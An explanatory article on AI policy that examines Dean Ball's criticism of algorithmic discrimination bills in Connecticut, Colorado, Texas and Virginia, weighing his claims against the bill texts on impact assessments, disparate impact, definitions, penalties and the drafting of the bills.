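# Dean Ball's critique of Virginia HB 2094 and similar algorithmic discrimination bills

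## Connecticut's SB 2 and the design the state bills share

Dean W. Ball is an American policy analyst who writes *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI policy. In 2024 and early 2025 he was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Dean Ball* lists both posts. In his newsletter he argued against a group of similar state bills whose sponsors wanted to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

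Colorado's governor signed one of these bills, SB 205, in May 2024. Virginia's legislature passed another, HB 2094, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025. Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state Senate three weeks before Colorado's governor signed SB 205, but it never became law. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Connecticut legislature's research office described the Colorado law as similar to SB 2.

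### What the bills require

The bills regulate AI by what a business uses it for. They start by defining a consequential decision as one that materially affects a person's access to something important, or its terms. The version of SB 2 that the Senate passed listed criminal justice assessments, education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A high-risk AI system is one that makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in it.

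Much of the bill's reach depends on what counts as a "substantial factor." Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank funded mostly by companies, summarized the Senate text in *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (2024). According to her summary, a substantial factor is one that assists in making the decision and can alter its outcome. If an employer has a program rank 300 applicants and then interviews the top ten, the ranking would seem to meet this definition, even though a person makes the final choice.

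The bills place duties on developers, which make or substantially modify an AI system, and on deployers, which use it. The committee draft of SB 2, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out most fully what each must write. The developer gives the deployer a statement of the system's intended uses and documentation of its known limitations, the type of data used to build it, and how the developer tested it and addressed possible bias. The developer also posts a public summary of its high-risk systems. It does not have to disclose trade secrets.

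The deployer has more duties. It may not use a high-risk system without a risk management program, a standing policy that names the people and procedures for finding and removing risks of discrimination. It must also complete an algorithmic impact assessment, which records the system's purpose and benefits, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, the system's input data and outputs, the performance measures, and how the system is monitored in use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The deployer must keep these documents for at least three years after it last uses the system and give them to the state on request if they are relevant to an investigation.

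People subject to a decision get notice that a high-risk system is in use. Under the Senate version, if the decision went against them, they could also learn the principal reason and the data behind it, correct wrong data, and appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible.

Developers and deployers have an overarching duty of reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. They must do what a careful business in their position would do to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. The required paperwork costs money, but completing it gives a business a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, so the state has to prove otherwise in a lawsuit.

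Only the attorney general could enforce the Senate version, and individuals could not sue under it. Until June 30, 2026, a business would have had 60 days to fix a violation. The committee draft had come closer to allowing private suits by letting people take complaints to the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. In *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), CBIA, the state's main business lobby, called that a back door to private suits and welcomed its removal.

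Colorado's act has the same structure. Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a duty of reasonable care and a presumption that those who comply with the act have met it. ADP (2024), a payroll company, tells employers that deployers must run a risk program, complete an impact assessment and post a statement on their website. A deployer that discovers algorithmic discrimination must also report it to the attorney general within 90 days, according to HR Dive. The act was to take effect on February 1, 2026, but legislators have since amended it and moved the date to January 1, 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

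### Disparate impact

The paperwork is meant to catch algorithmic discrimination, which the bills define to include unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. The definitions therefore cover disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effect on a protected group, even without proof that anyone intended it. *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, a Brookings commentary in favor of the theory, illustrates it with a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 50 pounds.

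Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 80 of the men and 30 of the women pass the lifting test. A rejected woman starts by showing the gap between the pass rates, 30 percent against 80. The employer can then raise the business-necessity defense, arguing that the job requires the test because the staff move heavy boxes all day. If that defense stands, she can still win by showing that a less discriminatory test would serve the employer equally well. For example, she might show that most packages weigh under 25 pounds, and that 95 men and 85 women pass at that weight. But if the boxes weigh 50 pounds and no machine can lift them, the employer wins, and the gap in hiring remains lawful. The same steps apply if the employer uses a résumé-screening program instead of a lifting test.

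These two bills define discrimination more narrowly than Ball's description of algorithmic bias policies, which he has described as treating any difference in outcomes between groups as discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) covers only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, and Connecticut's committee draft covered only what was "unjustified." Under either definition, the employer with the heavy boxes would not necessarily be discriminating.

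He had a point about intent, though, and Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, shared it. Polis signed his state's bill "with reservations." He told legislators that laws usually prohibit discriminatory conduct, while this one regulates "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent" (quoted in DLA Piper 2024). He also complained of a "complex compliance regime."

Federal law recognizes disparate impact in employment, housing and credit, but the Brookings commentary notes that no freestanding federal rule against it covers health care, education or the sale of goods and services. In those fields an effect might be "unjustified" without being "unlawful," so Connecticut's draft could have created liability where Colorado's wording would not.

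### Ball's objection to impact assessments

Ball published his earliest extended objection, the newsletter essay *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, in 2024, after SB 2 had failed. He wrote that mandatory assessments are "perhaps the worst possible way to regulate AI."

Ball compares algorithmic impact assessments to the environmental impact assessments that the United States began requiring for large numbers of construction projects in the 1970s. In his view, the environmental rules presumed that each project would harm nature until its backers proved otherwise, and this made it harder to build in America. He sees the same presumption in algorithmic impact assessments, which require a business to defend its software against a charge of discrimination before anyone has made one.

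The analogy is weaker than it sounds. A federal agency has to finish an environmental review before it approves a project, and opponents can sue to have the review redone. These two requirements cause much of the delay. Under SB 2, the deployer wrote its own assessment, or hired someone to write it, and kept it on file. No official had to approve it, and opponents could not sue over it. The assessment also had to cover the system's benefits, not only its risks. The remaining objection is the cost of preparing and keeping these assessments, which falls on every deployer in the covered fields, including those whose software harms nobody.

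Ball's second argument, which is about the technology, is better. Assessments came into use in the mid-2010s, when a typical AI system did one job. A bank might train a model on its past loan decisions and use it to sort new applications. Ball calls it "perfectly reasonable" to ask whether the bank discriminated in the years the records cover, and whether the records reflect the decisions it wants to make now. But a small company may use the same chatbot to answer customers, draft proposals and write invoices, and under some bills each use might need its own assessment. Ball argues that most businesses have no way of finding out how a general-purpose model's biases show up across all those settings. He accepts that the biases exist, citing research in which language models judged speakers of African American Vernacular English to be unintelligent or criminal, but he doubts that paperwork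 will fix them.

SB 2's committee draft partly addressed this. A single assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and the developer had to give the deployer the information needed to complete it. Ball does not mention this duty when he says that most such laws put the burden on the deployer. Most importantly, a system counted as high-risk only if someone had built and marketed it, or substantially modified it, for consequential decisions, which would have excluded an ordinary chatbot. The Senate version dropped that condition, so an employer who asked a chatbot to sort résumés might have had to assess a product that was not designed for hiring.

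A supporter would answer that the employer only has to assess how the model handles résumés, not the whole model, and that this can be tested. The Brookings commentary describes such a test of a general-purpose model in medicine. Researchers gave GPT-4 patient descriptions that differed only in race and gender, and found it less likely to recommend advanced imaging for Black patients. But the test took a team of computer scientists and medical researchers, which a firm of 60 people does not have.

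### Did SB 2 cover plumbers?

Ball argued in the essay that SB 2 could have reached electricians and plumbers. He reasoned that the bill covered decisions affecting access to "essential services," that home repair is arguably one of these, and that any automated decision affecting the availability of a plumber might therefore need an assessment. Whether he was right depends on which draft of the bill one reads, because senators rewrote the relevant definitions twice in the spring of 2024.

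| SB 2 in 2024 | Broadest category of covered service | AI systems that count as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Committee draft, March | "Essential good or service," with no definition | Built and marketed, or substantially modified, to make a covered decision or be a controlling factor in it |
| Amendment of April 17 | "Essential utility," such as electricity, heat, internet access or water | Makes a covered decision or is a controlling factor in it |
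| Senate version, April 24 | Neither phrase | Makes a covered decision or is a substantial factor in it |

Ball's reading of the committee draft as covering plumbing is fair, since nothing in the text excludes it and a family with a burst pipe would call it an essential service. His reading of which software the draft covers is less fair. A chatbot that helps a plumber word a price quote was not built or modified to control who gets service, though a program sold to plumbers for choosing customers or setting their prices might have been.

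The larger problem with Ball's example is that it depends on the phrase "essential good or service," which was removed from SB 2 a week before the Senate voted. The bill he called "now-dead" therefore did not contain it. None of the three drafts combined the broadest list of services with the broadest test for software.

The final version of SB 2 would have covered a plumbing company as an employer if it used software to screen applicants. Even then, a company with fewer than 50 full-time staff that did not train the system on its own data would have been exempt from the impact assessment. In *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), the lobby group CBIA pointed out that the bill never defined "training," and that a small employer who tuned hiring software with its own records would probably lose the exemption. That problem supports Ball's worry about small business better than the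 example he chose.

### Why supporters wanted assessments before harm

The best argument for assessing systems in advance is that victims of a biased system seldom find out. A rejected applicant doesn't see the pass rates of men and women, which only the employer or the software company could calculate, and she may not know that a program took part. In testimony to legislators about SB 2, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argued that if consumers, workers and regulators are unaware of a tool, they cannot challenge an employer's claim that the tool did not control the decision (Scherer, 2024).

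For that reason, he thought the committee draft was too weak. Its "controlling factor" test would let companies decide that the law did not apply to them, and he wanted the bill to cover any system that assists in a decision. He cited New York City's law on AI in hiring, which has a similarly narrow test. Researchers at Cornell, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had found few companies publishing the audits or notices it requires. The Senate's later "substantial factor" wording was closer to what Scherer wanted. The New York finding is also a problem for the bill's supporters, since it shows that companies may not do the paperwork.

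The Brookings commentary also argues that developers who know they will be held liable for unequal results, whatever they intended, have a reason to check their data and test the product while they can still change it. Its example is Amazon's résumé screener, which was trained on ten years of applications and learned to mark down résumés that mentioned a women's college. Amazon scrapped it in 2017. The commentary uses such cases to argue for liability, which one could support without supporting impact assessments. SB 2 tied the two together through the presumption of reasonable care.

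### Where the bills came from

Ball also had a theory about why such similar bills kept appearing. In the autumn of 2024, in an essay called "California, Hold My Beer," mostly about the first Texas draft, he told readers of Hyperdimensional that the Future of Privacy Forum was spearheading a multistate effort and that a "well-funded, sophisticated organization" had drafted the core of the bill. The vehicle was the Forum's Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. He listed four members of the group's steering committee who had each sponsored a bill:

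- Michelle Maldonado, Virginia HB 747
- Robert Rodriguez, Colorado SB 205
- James Maroney, Connecticut SB 2, which Ball called "the least offensive of this family of bills"
- Giovanni Capriglione, the Texas draft

Three are Democrats and Capriglione is a Republican. Maroney chaired the committee.

The Forum, by contrast, calls itself a "neutral facilitator" on its page about the group, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. It says that it provided an administrative platform while the lawmakers chose the agenda, and that the group did not aim to advance particular proposals, though individual members might release model bills of their own. In February 2025 the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, answered the critics in a statement attached to the Future of Privacy Forum's (2024) announcement of the group's expansion. He wrote that the Forum had played no role in the Texas bill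 and that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. He denied that the Forum worked to import European-style regulation, another of Ball's charges. He also announced that the Forum would stop supporting the group to protect its own reputation for nonpartisanship.

By then Ball had restated his case more carefully in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025), conceding that nobody could say who "led" the creation of the bills. He cited their shared mechanisms and often identical language, favorable op-eds by Forum staff, and legislators' public thanks to them, and concluded that the Forum was hardly "an entirely neutral facilitator." He added that nearly every state legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill. His own list of that year's bills does not support this, since four of the committee's ten legislators came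 from Alaska, Florida and Minnesota, which are not on it.

Other documents support part of his account. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the Colorado act to a workgroup of about 30 lawmakers that the Future of Privacy Forum organized. In *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, members of the group wrote that they were working together on bills for 2025 and would release draft models. The Forum wrote in a report on state legislation that it "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals," which goes beyond hosting meetings.

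By their own account, the sponsors coordinated with one another. None of these documents shows the Forum's staff writing a bill, and for Texas the Forum named a different partner. It is hard to tell from outside whether the Forum wrote any of the bills, because the group's sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to report who said what.

### What became of SB 2

SB 2 failed because Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, opposed it. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) reported that the Senate passed the bill 24 to 12 on party lines on April 24, 2024, two days after a compromise offer failed to persuade him. Lamont, a former businessman, feared that the bill would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier among the states, according to the Associated Press' *Connecticut lawmakers adjourn session,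 fail to pass AI regulations* (2024). He threatened a veto, and the House let the session end on May 8 without voting on it.

Maroney tried again in 2025. The new SB 2 left committee with the duty of reasonable care intact and extended to a third kind of business, the "integrator," according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May the Senate cut the bill back, removing the ban on algorithmic discrimination. For high-risk systems, the amended bill kept only disclosure, a chance to correct data, and a right to appeal, according to the Office of Legislative Research's analysis of it. Senator Gary Winfield of New Haven voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it," News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* reported. Lamont replied that the state's consumer protection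 laws were already strong. The House again did not pass the bill. In a July 2025 statement from the Connecticut Senate Democrats, Maroney blamed the governor's veto threat.

Lamont did sign an AI law, SB 5, at the end of May 2026. Many of its 39 sections cover subjects far from SB 2, such as companion chatbots and children's use of social media. It keeps part of SB 2's design, but only for employment. Developers of hiring and promotion tools must give employers information about them, and employers must tell applicants and workers that a tool is in use, what it is for and what personal data it uses. These duties begin on October 1, 2027, and the attorney general enforces them. SB 5 also keeps the term "substantial factor" but narrows it to tools that meaningfully alter the outcome, whereas SB 2 covered anything capable of altering it.

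The enacted law drops the impact assessment and the single framework that covered sectors such as lending, housing and health care. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* notes that it imposes no risk assessments or internal governance duties on employers and does not address "algorithmic discrimination" as a category. Legislators instead amended the state's existing human rights statute. An employer can no longer defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to the software, and a court may consider any anti-bias testing the employer has done. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* observes, this gives employers a strong reason to test their tools, though the law doesn't require it.

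## The early Texas drafts of TRAIGA

Five months after SB 2 failed in Connecticut, a Republican legislator in Texas took up the same design. Representative Giovanni Capriglione emailed stakeholders a 41-page draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, or TRAIGA, in October 2024, according to GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*. The draft put duties on developers, deployers, and "distributors," such as cloud companies that offer other firms' models. It banned some AI systems and created a state council with power to write rules. It exempted small businesses.

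Ball attacked the draft in "California, Hold My Beer," an essay in Hyperdimensional. Capriglione filed a revised version, HB 1709, just before Christmas, and Ball reviewed it on January 2, 2025, in another Hyperdimensional essay, "Texas Plows Ahead." He called it "the most aggressive AI regulation America has seen" with a serious chance of becoming law.

### Bans on what a system could do

Ball's strongest objection to the October draft was to two of its bans. One covered any system that "infers, or is capable of inferring, the emotions of a natural person" without that person's consent, whatever the system's intended use. The other covered systems capable of inferring someone's race, sex, religious beliefs or political opinions from biometric identifiers. Ball gave the example of a man talking to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Because the model could infer his sex from his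 voice, OpenAI would have broken the law by offering it, even if the model never did so.

He read the text correctly. Only the emotion ban had an exception for consent, and it would not have helped much, because a user could paste in a colleague's email and ask whether she sounds angry without her consent. The draft also let individuals sue to stop violations of the bans that affected them, but not for damages.

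HB 1709 fixed most of this. Capriglione deleted the emotion ban and limited the other to systems built or used "with the specific purpose" of inferring such traits. The words "capable of" survived only in a ban on systems that could produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Ball's January essay lists several improvements but omits this change, though it removed the flaw behind his most striking claim. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who largely supported the bill, thought the remaining "capable of" ban raised free-speech concerns, as Meyer reported in the Fortune article *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (2025). An image generator that refuses requests for such material may still be "capable" of producing it if a user finds a way around the refusal.

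### Open-source models

The October draft exempted developers who released their models as open source, but only if they took "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody could use the model as a high-risk system without substantially modifying it. Ball objected that the draft did not define these steps and that a developer has no control over a model once people have downloaded it. An employer can use a downloaded language model to rank résumés, for example, without modifying it.

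Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 1709) made the problem worse by defining an open-source system as one that people may use "for any purpose" without permission. A developer could not meet the exemption's condition with a license that forbids use in hiring, because the model would then no longer count as open source. As Ball argued, the exemption covered almost no general-purpose models.

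He went further and told open-source developers that every provision probably applied to them, including the liability. That is doubtful, because developers had to guard against discrimination only from a system's "intended and contracted uses," and a lab that releases a general chatbot has arguably neither intended nor contracted for résumé ranking. Both drafts also treated a business that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one as a developer. This rule would have helped the lab, but an employer that used the chatbot to rank résumés would have taken on a developer's duties as well as its own. The rule therefore supports Ball's complaint about burdens on ordinary businesses better than his complaint about open source.

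### The Texas AI Council

Ball called the proposed council the most powerful AI regulator in America. It could adopt "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment," and he argued that a word as vague as "ethical" would let it regulate almost anything. He also expected special interests to capture it.

The drafts did limit the council to rules "necessary to administer its duties." In the October draft, this limit barely constrained the council, because one of those duties was to ensure that AI development in Texas was safe, ethical and in the public interest. HB 1709 narrowed that duty to finding gaps in existing Texas law and recommending changes to the legislature, but it kept the same list of permitted rules. Whether the council could have bound private companies was debatable, but Ball treated the question as settled.

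Both of Ball's essays wrongly name the council among the bodies that would enforce the law. Neither draft gave it power to sue or fine anyone. The attorney general's penalties applied to the chapter that contained the duties and bans, while the council's rules fell under a different chapter, which had no penalties. A court might still have used the council's standards to decide what counted as reasonable care.

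### Does the bill need disparate impact?

The October draft defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact." Ball took this to mean that any unequal effect on a protected group would count, and that a single case could force a product off the market until someone fixed it. He passed over the word "unlawful," which preserves the business-necessity defense, as he had with the Colorado act. The duty to withdraw a product also applied only when the bill's requirements, chiefly reasonable care, had not been met, and one bad result does not prove a lack of reasonable care. His objection to the rules for distributors was stronger, because they had to withdraw a system as soon as they had reason to think it noncompliant, and a cloud company seldom knows how its customers make hiring decisions.

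HB 1709 cut the words "differential treatment or impact" and referred only to "unlawful discrimination." Ball welcomed the change but thought it would achieve little. Courts already accept disparate impact in some fields, so "unlawful discrimination" would still include it unless the bill ruled it out.

Ball next argued that most of the bill would have little point without disparate impact. If only deliberate discrimination counted, he wrote, companies would be filling long documents with assurances that they were not discriminating on purpose.

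Supporters could accept nearly all of this, since they wanted assessments to catch harm that nobody intended. An assessment would have some use even under an intent standard. If an employer recorded in March that its software rejected far more women than men, and ran it unchanged for another year, it could hardly claim not to have known. But that is a weak reason to make every covered business write one. The remaining dispute is over disparate impact itself, and Ball offers little argument about it. He calls the theory culturally contentious and says that the bill conflicts with Republican priorities, which is a prediction about politics and doesn't address whether the theory is sound.

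Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Alphabet and Microsoft, objected to the bill. She told Fortune that federal and state discrimination laws already apply to AI, so TRAIGA would add a third layer of law.

### Seven uses of AI in hiring

Ball credited HB 1709 with removing individuals' right to sue and with defining "substantial factor." The right to sue had covered only the banned uses, so removing it did not affect claims about hiring or lending. The new definition was a larger change than he suggested. He wrote that the October draft had left "substantial factor" undefined, but that draft mainly used a different test, "contributing factor," which it defined to include any factor that someone intended to consider. Under HB 1709, an AI output was a substantial factor only if it was considered in the decision, was likely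 to alter the outcome, and was "weighed more heavily than any other factor."

Ball thought the bill was still far too broad. As an example, he described an employer who uses seven different AI systems to fill one job. In his view, each system would need its own impact assessment. The table applies the new test to the seven systems.

| Use of AI in Ball's example | Would its output outweigh every other factor? |
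|---|---|
| Drafting the job description | Normally not; nobody weighs the wording when choosing whom to hire |
| Targeting job advertisements on social media | Possibly, though the platform runs the software |
| Blocking bots from the application page | Yes, if it shuts out a real applicant and nobody checks |
| Filtering applications | Yes, if the employer considers only the people it picks |
| Scheduling interviews and contacting candidates | Normally not, unless it also picks whom to contact |
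| Extracting information from résumés | Usually not; it supplies facts for others to weigh |
| Setting the salary | Yes, if the employer adopts its figure |

Ball answers that each use involves its own decision, and the bill did cover "any decision" with a material effect on access to a job. If the language model adds a degree requirement that the job doesn't need, and nobody removes it, the model has shut people out. Even a scheduling program could do so by offering only Saturday interviews, which an observant Jewish applicant could not attend. A discrimination law has reason to cover both cases. But polishing the employer's own wording or finding a free hour on Tuesday would not have a material effect on access to the job. An employer may not know in advance which kind of case it has, so a cautious one might write all seven assessments.

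The fines in the example are also too high. Ball wrote that the employer could face between $350,000 and $1.4 million for failing to write the assessments or to follow its own plans. HB 1709 set fines of $50,000 to $100,000 for each ordinary violation that a company failed to fix, up from a range of $5,000 to $10,000 in the October draft. Ball doesn't show his calculation, but his lower figure equals seven violations at $50,000. Seven at $100,000 make only $700,000. His upper figure equals seven violations at $200,000, the maximum in a higher tier for banned uses and for violations that cannot be cured. It also equals fourteen violations at $100,000, if each system counts twice, once for a missing assessment and once for a neglected risk policy.

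Neither version fits the employer in Ball's example, who fails to write the assessments "because, say, they did not know about the law." The attorney general would have had to give a company 30 days' written notice and could not have sued if it fixed the violation and documented the fix. An employer that had never heard of TRAIGA could therefore have written its assessments after receiving the notice and paid no fine. If it ignored the notice, and only the filter, the bot blocker and the salary tool met the test, its fines for missing assessments would have totaled $150,000 to $300,000.

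Ball also expected assessments to need constant rewriting, because a "substantial modification" required a new one and developers modify leading language models almost monthly. HB 1709 defined substantial modifications as deliberate changes that increased the risk of algorithmic discrimination, so many updates would not have qualified.

A change that Ball does not mention might have taken hiring out of the bill. A consequential decision had to affect a "consumer." The October draft defined this as any Texas resident, but Capriglione's HB 1709 excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context," which seems to describe a person applying for a job. The bill still listed employment among the covered decisions, and courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that leaves some of its words without effect. The exclusion was probably a drafting mistake, but any employer that the state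 sued would have raised it as a defense.

### Would liability lead to censorship?

Ball predicted that liability for language models would guarantee, "beyond a shadow of a doubt," that companies would heavily censor the models' outputs to avoid offending anyone. He found it comical that the same bill directed the new council to investigate tools designed to censor users.

"Mass censorship" overstates the effect of the liability rule. The duty of care concerned unlawful discrimination by systems that weigh heavily in decisions about things such as jobs and loans, so it did not cover a chatbot that merely tells an offensive joke. A nervous developer might train its model to refuse questions about job applicants, but that is a much smaller effect.

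Another clause gives the prediction more support. HB 1709 excluded certain chatbots that only provide information or answer questions, if an acceptable use policy prohibited "content that is discriminatory or harmful." A company could therefore qualify for the exclusion by restricting what its chatbot generates. Ball had quoted an earlier version of this clause in October, though for a different purpose. The bill also barred anyone from interpreting it as imposing a requirement that harms free speech, but companies could still have restricted their own products out of caution. Because HB 1709 never became law, the prediction was never tested.

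### Scherer's reply

Ball considered the bill a great example of the "Brussels Effect," in which other jurisdictions copy or adapt European Union rules. Scherer replied in Fortune that TRAIGA was "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the EU's AI Act. Both can be right, because a state can borrow from a law and still demand less. A lawyer writing on Mondaq observed that HB 1709's ban on "subliminal techniques" basically followed the European wording. Meyer noted that Texas appeared to go further than the EU on one point, requiring developers to keep detailed records of their training data, whereas the EU asks for summaries.

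Scherer mainly complained that HB 1709 was too weak, and he blamed the definition that Ball had called too expansive. He had objected to SB 2's "controlling factor" test on similar grounds. Under the Texas definition, he said, companies could escape the law "by simply assigning a human to rubber-stamp algorithmic 'recommendations.'" A recruiter might approve a program's shortlist in two minutes, and the employer could still claim that the recruiter's judgment had counted for more than the program's output. The October draft had offered some protection by requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Capriglione removed that requirement in HB 1709.

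Both men had a point, because the test depended on how much weight an employer gave each factor, which is hard to measure and easy to misreport. Careful employers would have read the test broadly and paid for assessments they did not need, while careless ones would have hired someone to rubber-stamp decisions. That is a worse result than either critic described, because the costs would have fallen mainly on the businesses least likely to discriminate.

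### HB 149

HB 1709 never reached a House committee. The tech industry had called it too broad and burdensome, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). Capriglione was still defending it in February, citing "algorithmic biases" and "censorship concerns" as reasons to demand accountability. On March 14, 2025, he replaced it with HB 149, which kept the name TRAIGA but dropped the framework of high-risk systems and consequential decisions, along with the impact assessments, developers' reports, risk policies and duty of reasonable care.

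The House passed HB 149 by 146 to 3 and the Senate by 31 to 0. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a ..." It adds that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show such intent. A gap between groups can still serve as evidence alongside, for instance, an email in which a manager asks for software that will screen out older applicants. The clause applies only to this section of the law, so a worker can still bring a disparate-impact claim under existing employment law.

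Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, pointed out that Texas already prohibited intentional discrimination, so the new rule adds little. The rule also exempts insurers covered by other discrimination statutes and treats federally insured banks as compliant if they follow banking law.

Capriglione's rewrite dropped disparate impact and the paperwork together, which fits Ball's argument that the paperwork depended on disparate impact. It doesn't prove that argument, because industry had objected to the paperwork anyway. The rewrite also narrowed two other provisions Ball had criticized. The council may no longer adopt rules that are "binding for any entity," and the remaining ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material covers only systems developed or distributed with that "sole intent."

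On censorship, Capriglione's second *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, HB 149, at first went in the opposite direction from the one Ball feared. As filed, it barred online services from using AI to remove or demote users for political speech. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* quoted Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University as saying that the US Supreme Court had more or less rejected such provisions. The final law omits the ban. It also omits the right to appeal harmful decisions by an AI system and get an explanation, which the filed version had kept.

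After the signing, Capriglione told the IAPP, "We didn't want to be overburdensome," and said legislators had been "listening to industry." He contrasted Colorado's regulation of high-risk uses with the Texas law's focus on harm from misuse. To show that penalties could still be severe, he described an insurer that might owe one for each of 5,000 homeowners its AI tool wrongly denied coverage. At $80,000 each, the minimum for violations that cannot be cured, the total would be $400 million. But the discrimination section exempts most insurers, and the state would have to prove intent.

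Only the attorney general can bring a case under TRAIGA, and a business first has 60 days to fix the violation. Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked the bill's focus on real harms but told The Texas Tribune that such laws often amount to "a lot of nice words" unless citizens can sue. The attorney general can demand information under the law only after receiving a complaint through an online portal, which he was not required to open until September 1, 2026, eight months after the law took effect.

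No case under the discrimination section appears to have become public by early December 2026. The state's best-known action against an AI company relies on other laws. In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

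## Virginia's HB 2094 and the veto

While HB 1709 was stalling in Texas, Virginia's legislature passed a bill with the same basic design. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, the Democrat who had sponsored HB 747, filed HB 2094 on January 7, 2025. According to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025), the House passed an early version 51 to 47 on February 4. The Senate rewrote it and passed it 21 to 19 on February 19, and the House accepted the Senate's text 52 to 46 the next day. The bill would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

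### What the legislature passed

The final text of HB 2094 keeps the paperwork requirements and the duty of reasonable care from the Connecticut and Colorado bills. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025).

Virginia's HB 2094 differed from Colorado's law mainly in its definition of "substantial factor." Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* explains that in Colorado, an AI output qualifies if it "assists in" making a decision and can alter the outcome. Under HB 2094, the output also had to be the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that a business used it without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or "meaningful consideration by a human."

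Suppose a landlord's software scores rental applicants, and an agent glances at each score before rejecting everyone below 600. Colorado's definition covers the software. Whether Virginia's does depends on how a court reads the word "or." The bill applies if a lack of meaningful consideration is enough, since a glance is not meaningful consideration, but not if human involvement must also be missing. Legislators directed courts to read the bill's consumer protections broadly, which would have helped a rejected applicant argue that the bill applied.

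Virginia's final bill also covered fewer decisions than Colorado's law, which applies to the cost and terms of a service as well as its denial. Maldonado's original bill included cost and terms, but a House committee cut those words in January. The final bill would therefore not have covered a landlord whose software demanded a double deposit from some tenants without turning them away.

HB 2094 was, however, stricter on small businesses than Colorado's 2024 act, which excuses many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program and the impact assessment. HB 2094 had no such exemption. The original bill made a deployer's size and costs relevant to what its risk program must contain, but the final text did not.

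Only the attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the violation was willful, plus the state's legal costs. The attorney general could give a business 45 days to fix a problem but did not have to. Ball imagined a Texas employer that failed to write seven assessments, and he put its minimum penalty at $350,000. In Virginia, the maximum would have been $7,000 plus costs, unless the violations were willful. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget reported that the attorney general's office expected to need three more staff, at $425,475 a year.

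### The version Ball read

Ball published "The EU AI Act is Coming to America" on February 13, six days before the Senate vote. He quotes Virginia's list of what an impact assessment must contain, and his list has seven items, as does the bill Maldonado filed, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025). On January 27, a committee added an eighth item, an analysis of the system's validity and reliability, which the final act kept. Ball was probably working from the filed version, which was five weeks old.

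Ball's most important mistake was to name Virginia as a state whose bill has "a private right of action, meaning anyone can sue." Maldonado's original bill and the final act both gave the attorney general exclusive power to enforce the law and expressly ruled out private suits, so the old text does not explain the mistake. It matters because Ball predicted "many lawsuits" and used that prediction to argue that the American bills could cost more than Europe's.

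He also argued that the states were going further than the European Union on liability, since the European Commission had just announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. But that directive would have made it easier for injured people to claim damages, while HB 2094 gave them no new claim. The version Ball quoted placed the duty of reasonable care on deployers and distributors, and the January committee extended it to developers.

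### How much came from the EU AI Act

Ball's best evidence of copying is a four-part exemption. Under both the EU's AI Act and HB 2094, a system can avoid high-risk status if it is meant to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. Several phrases are identical, and Ball was right to call this borrowing.

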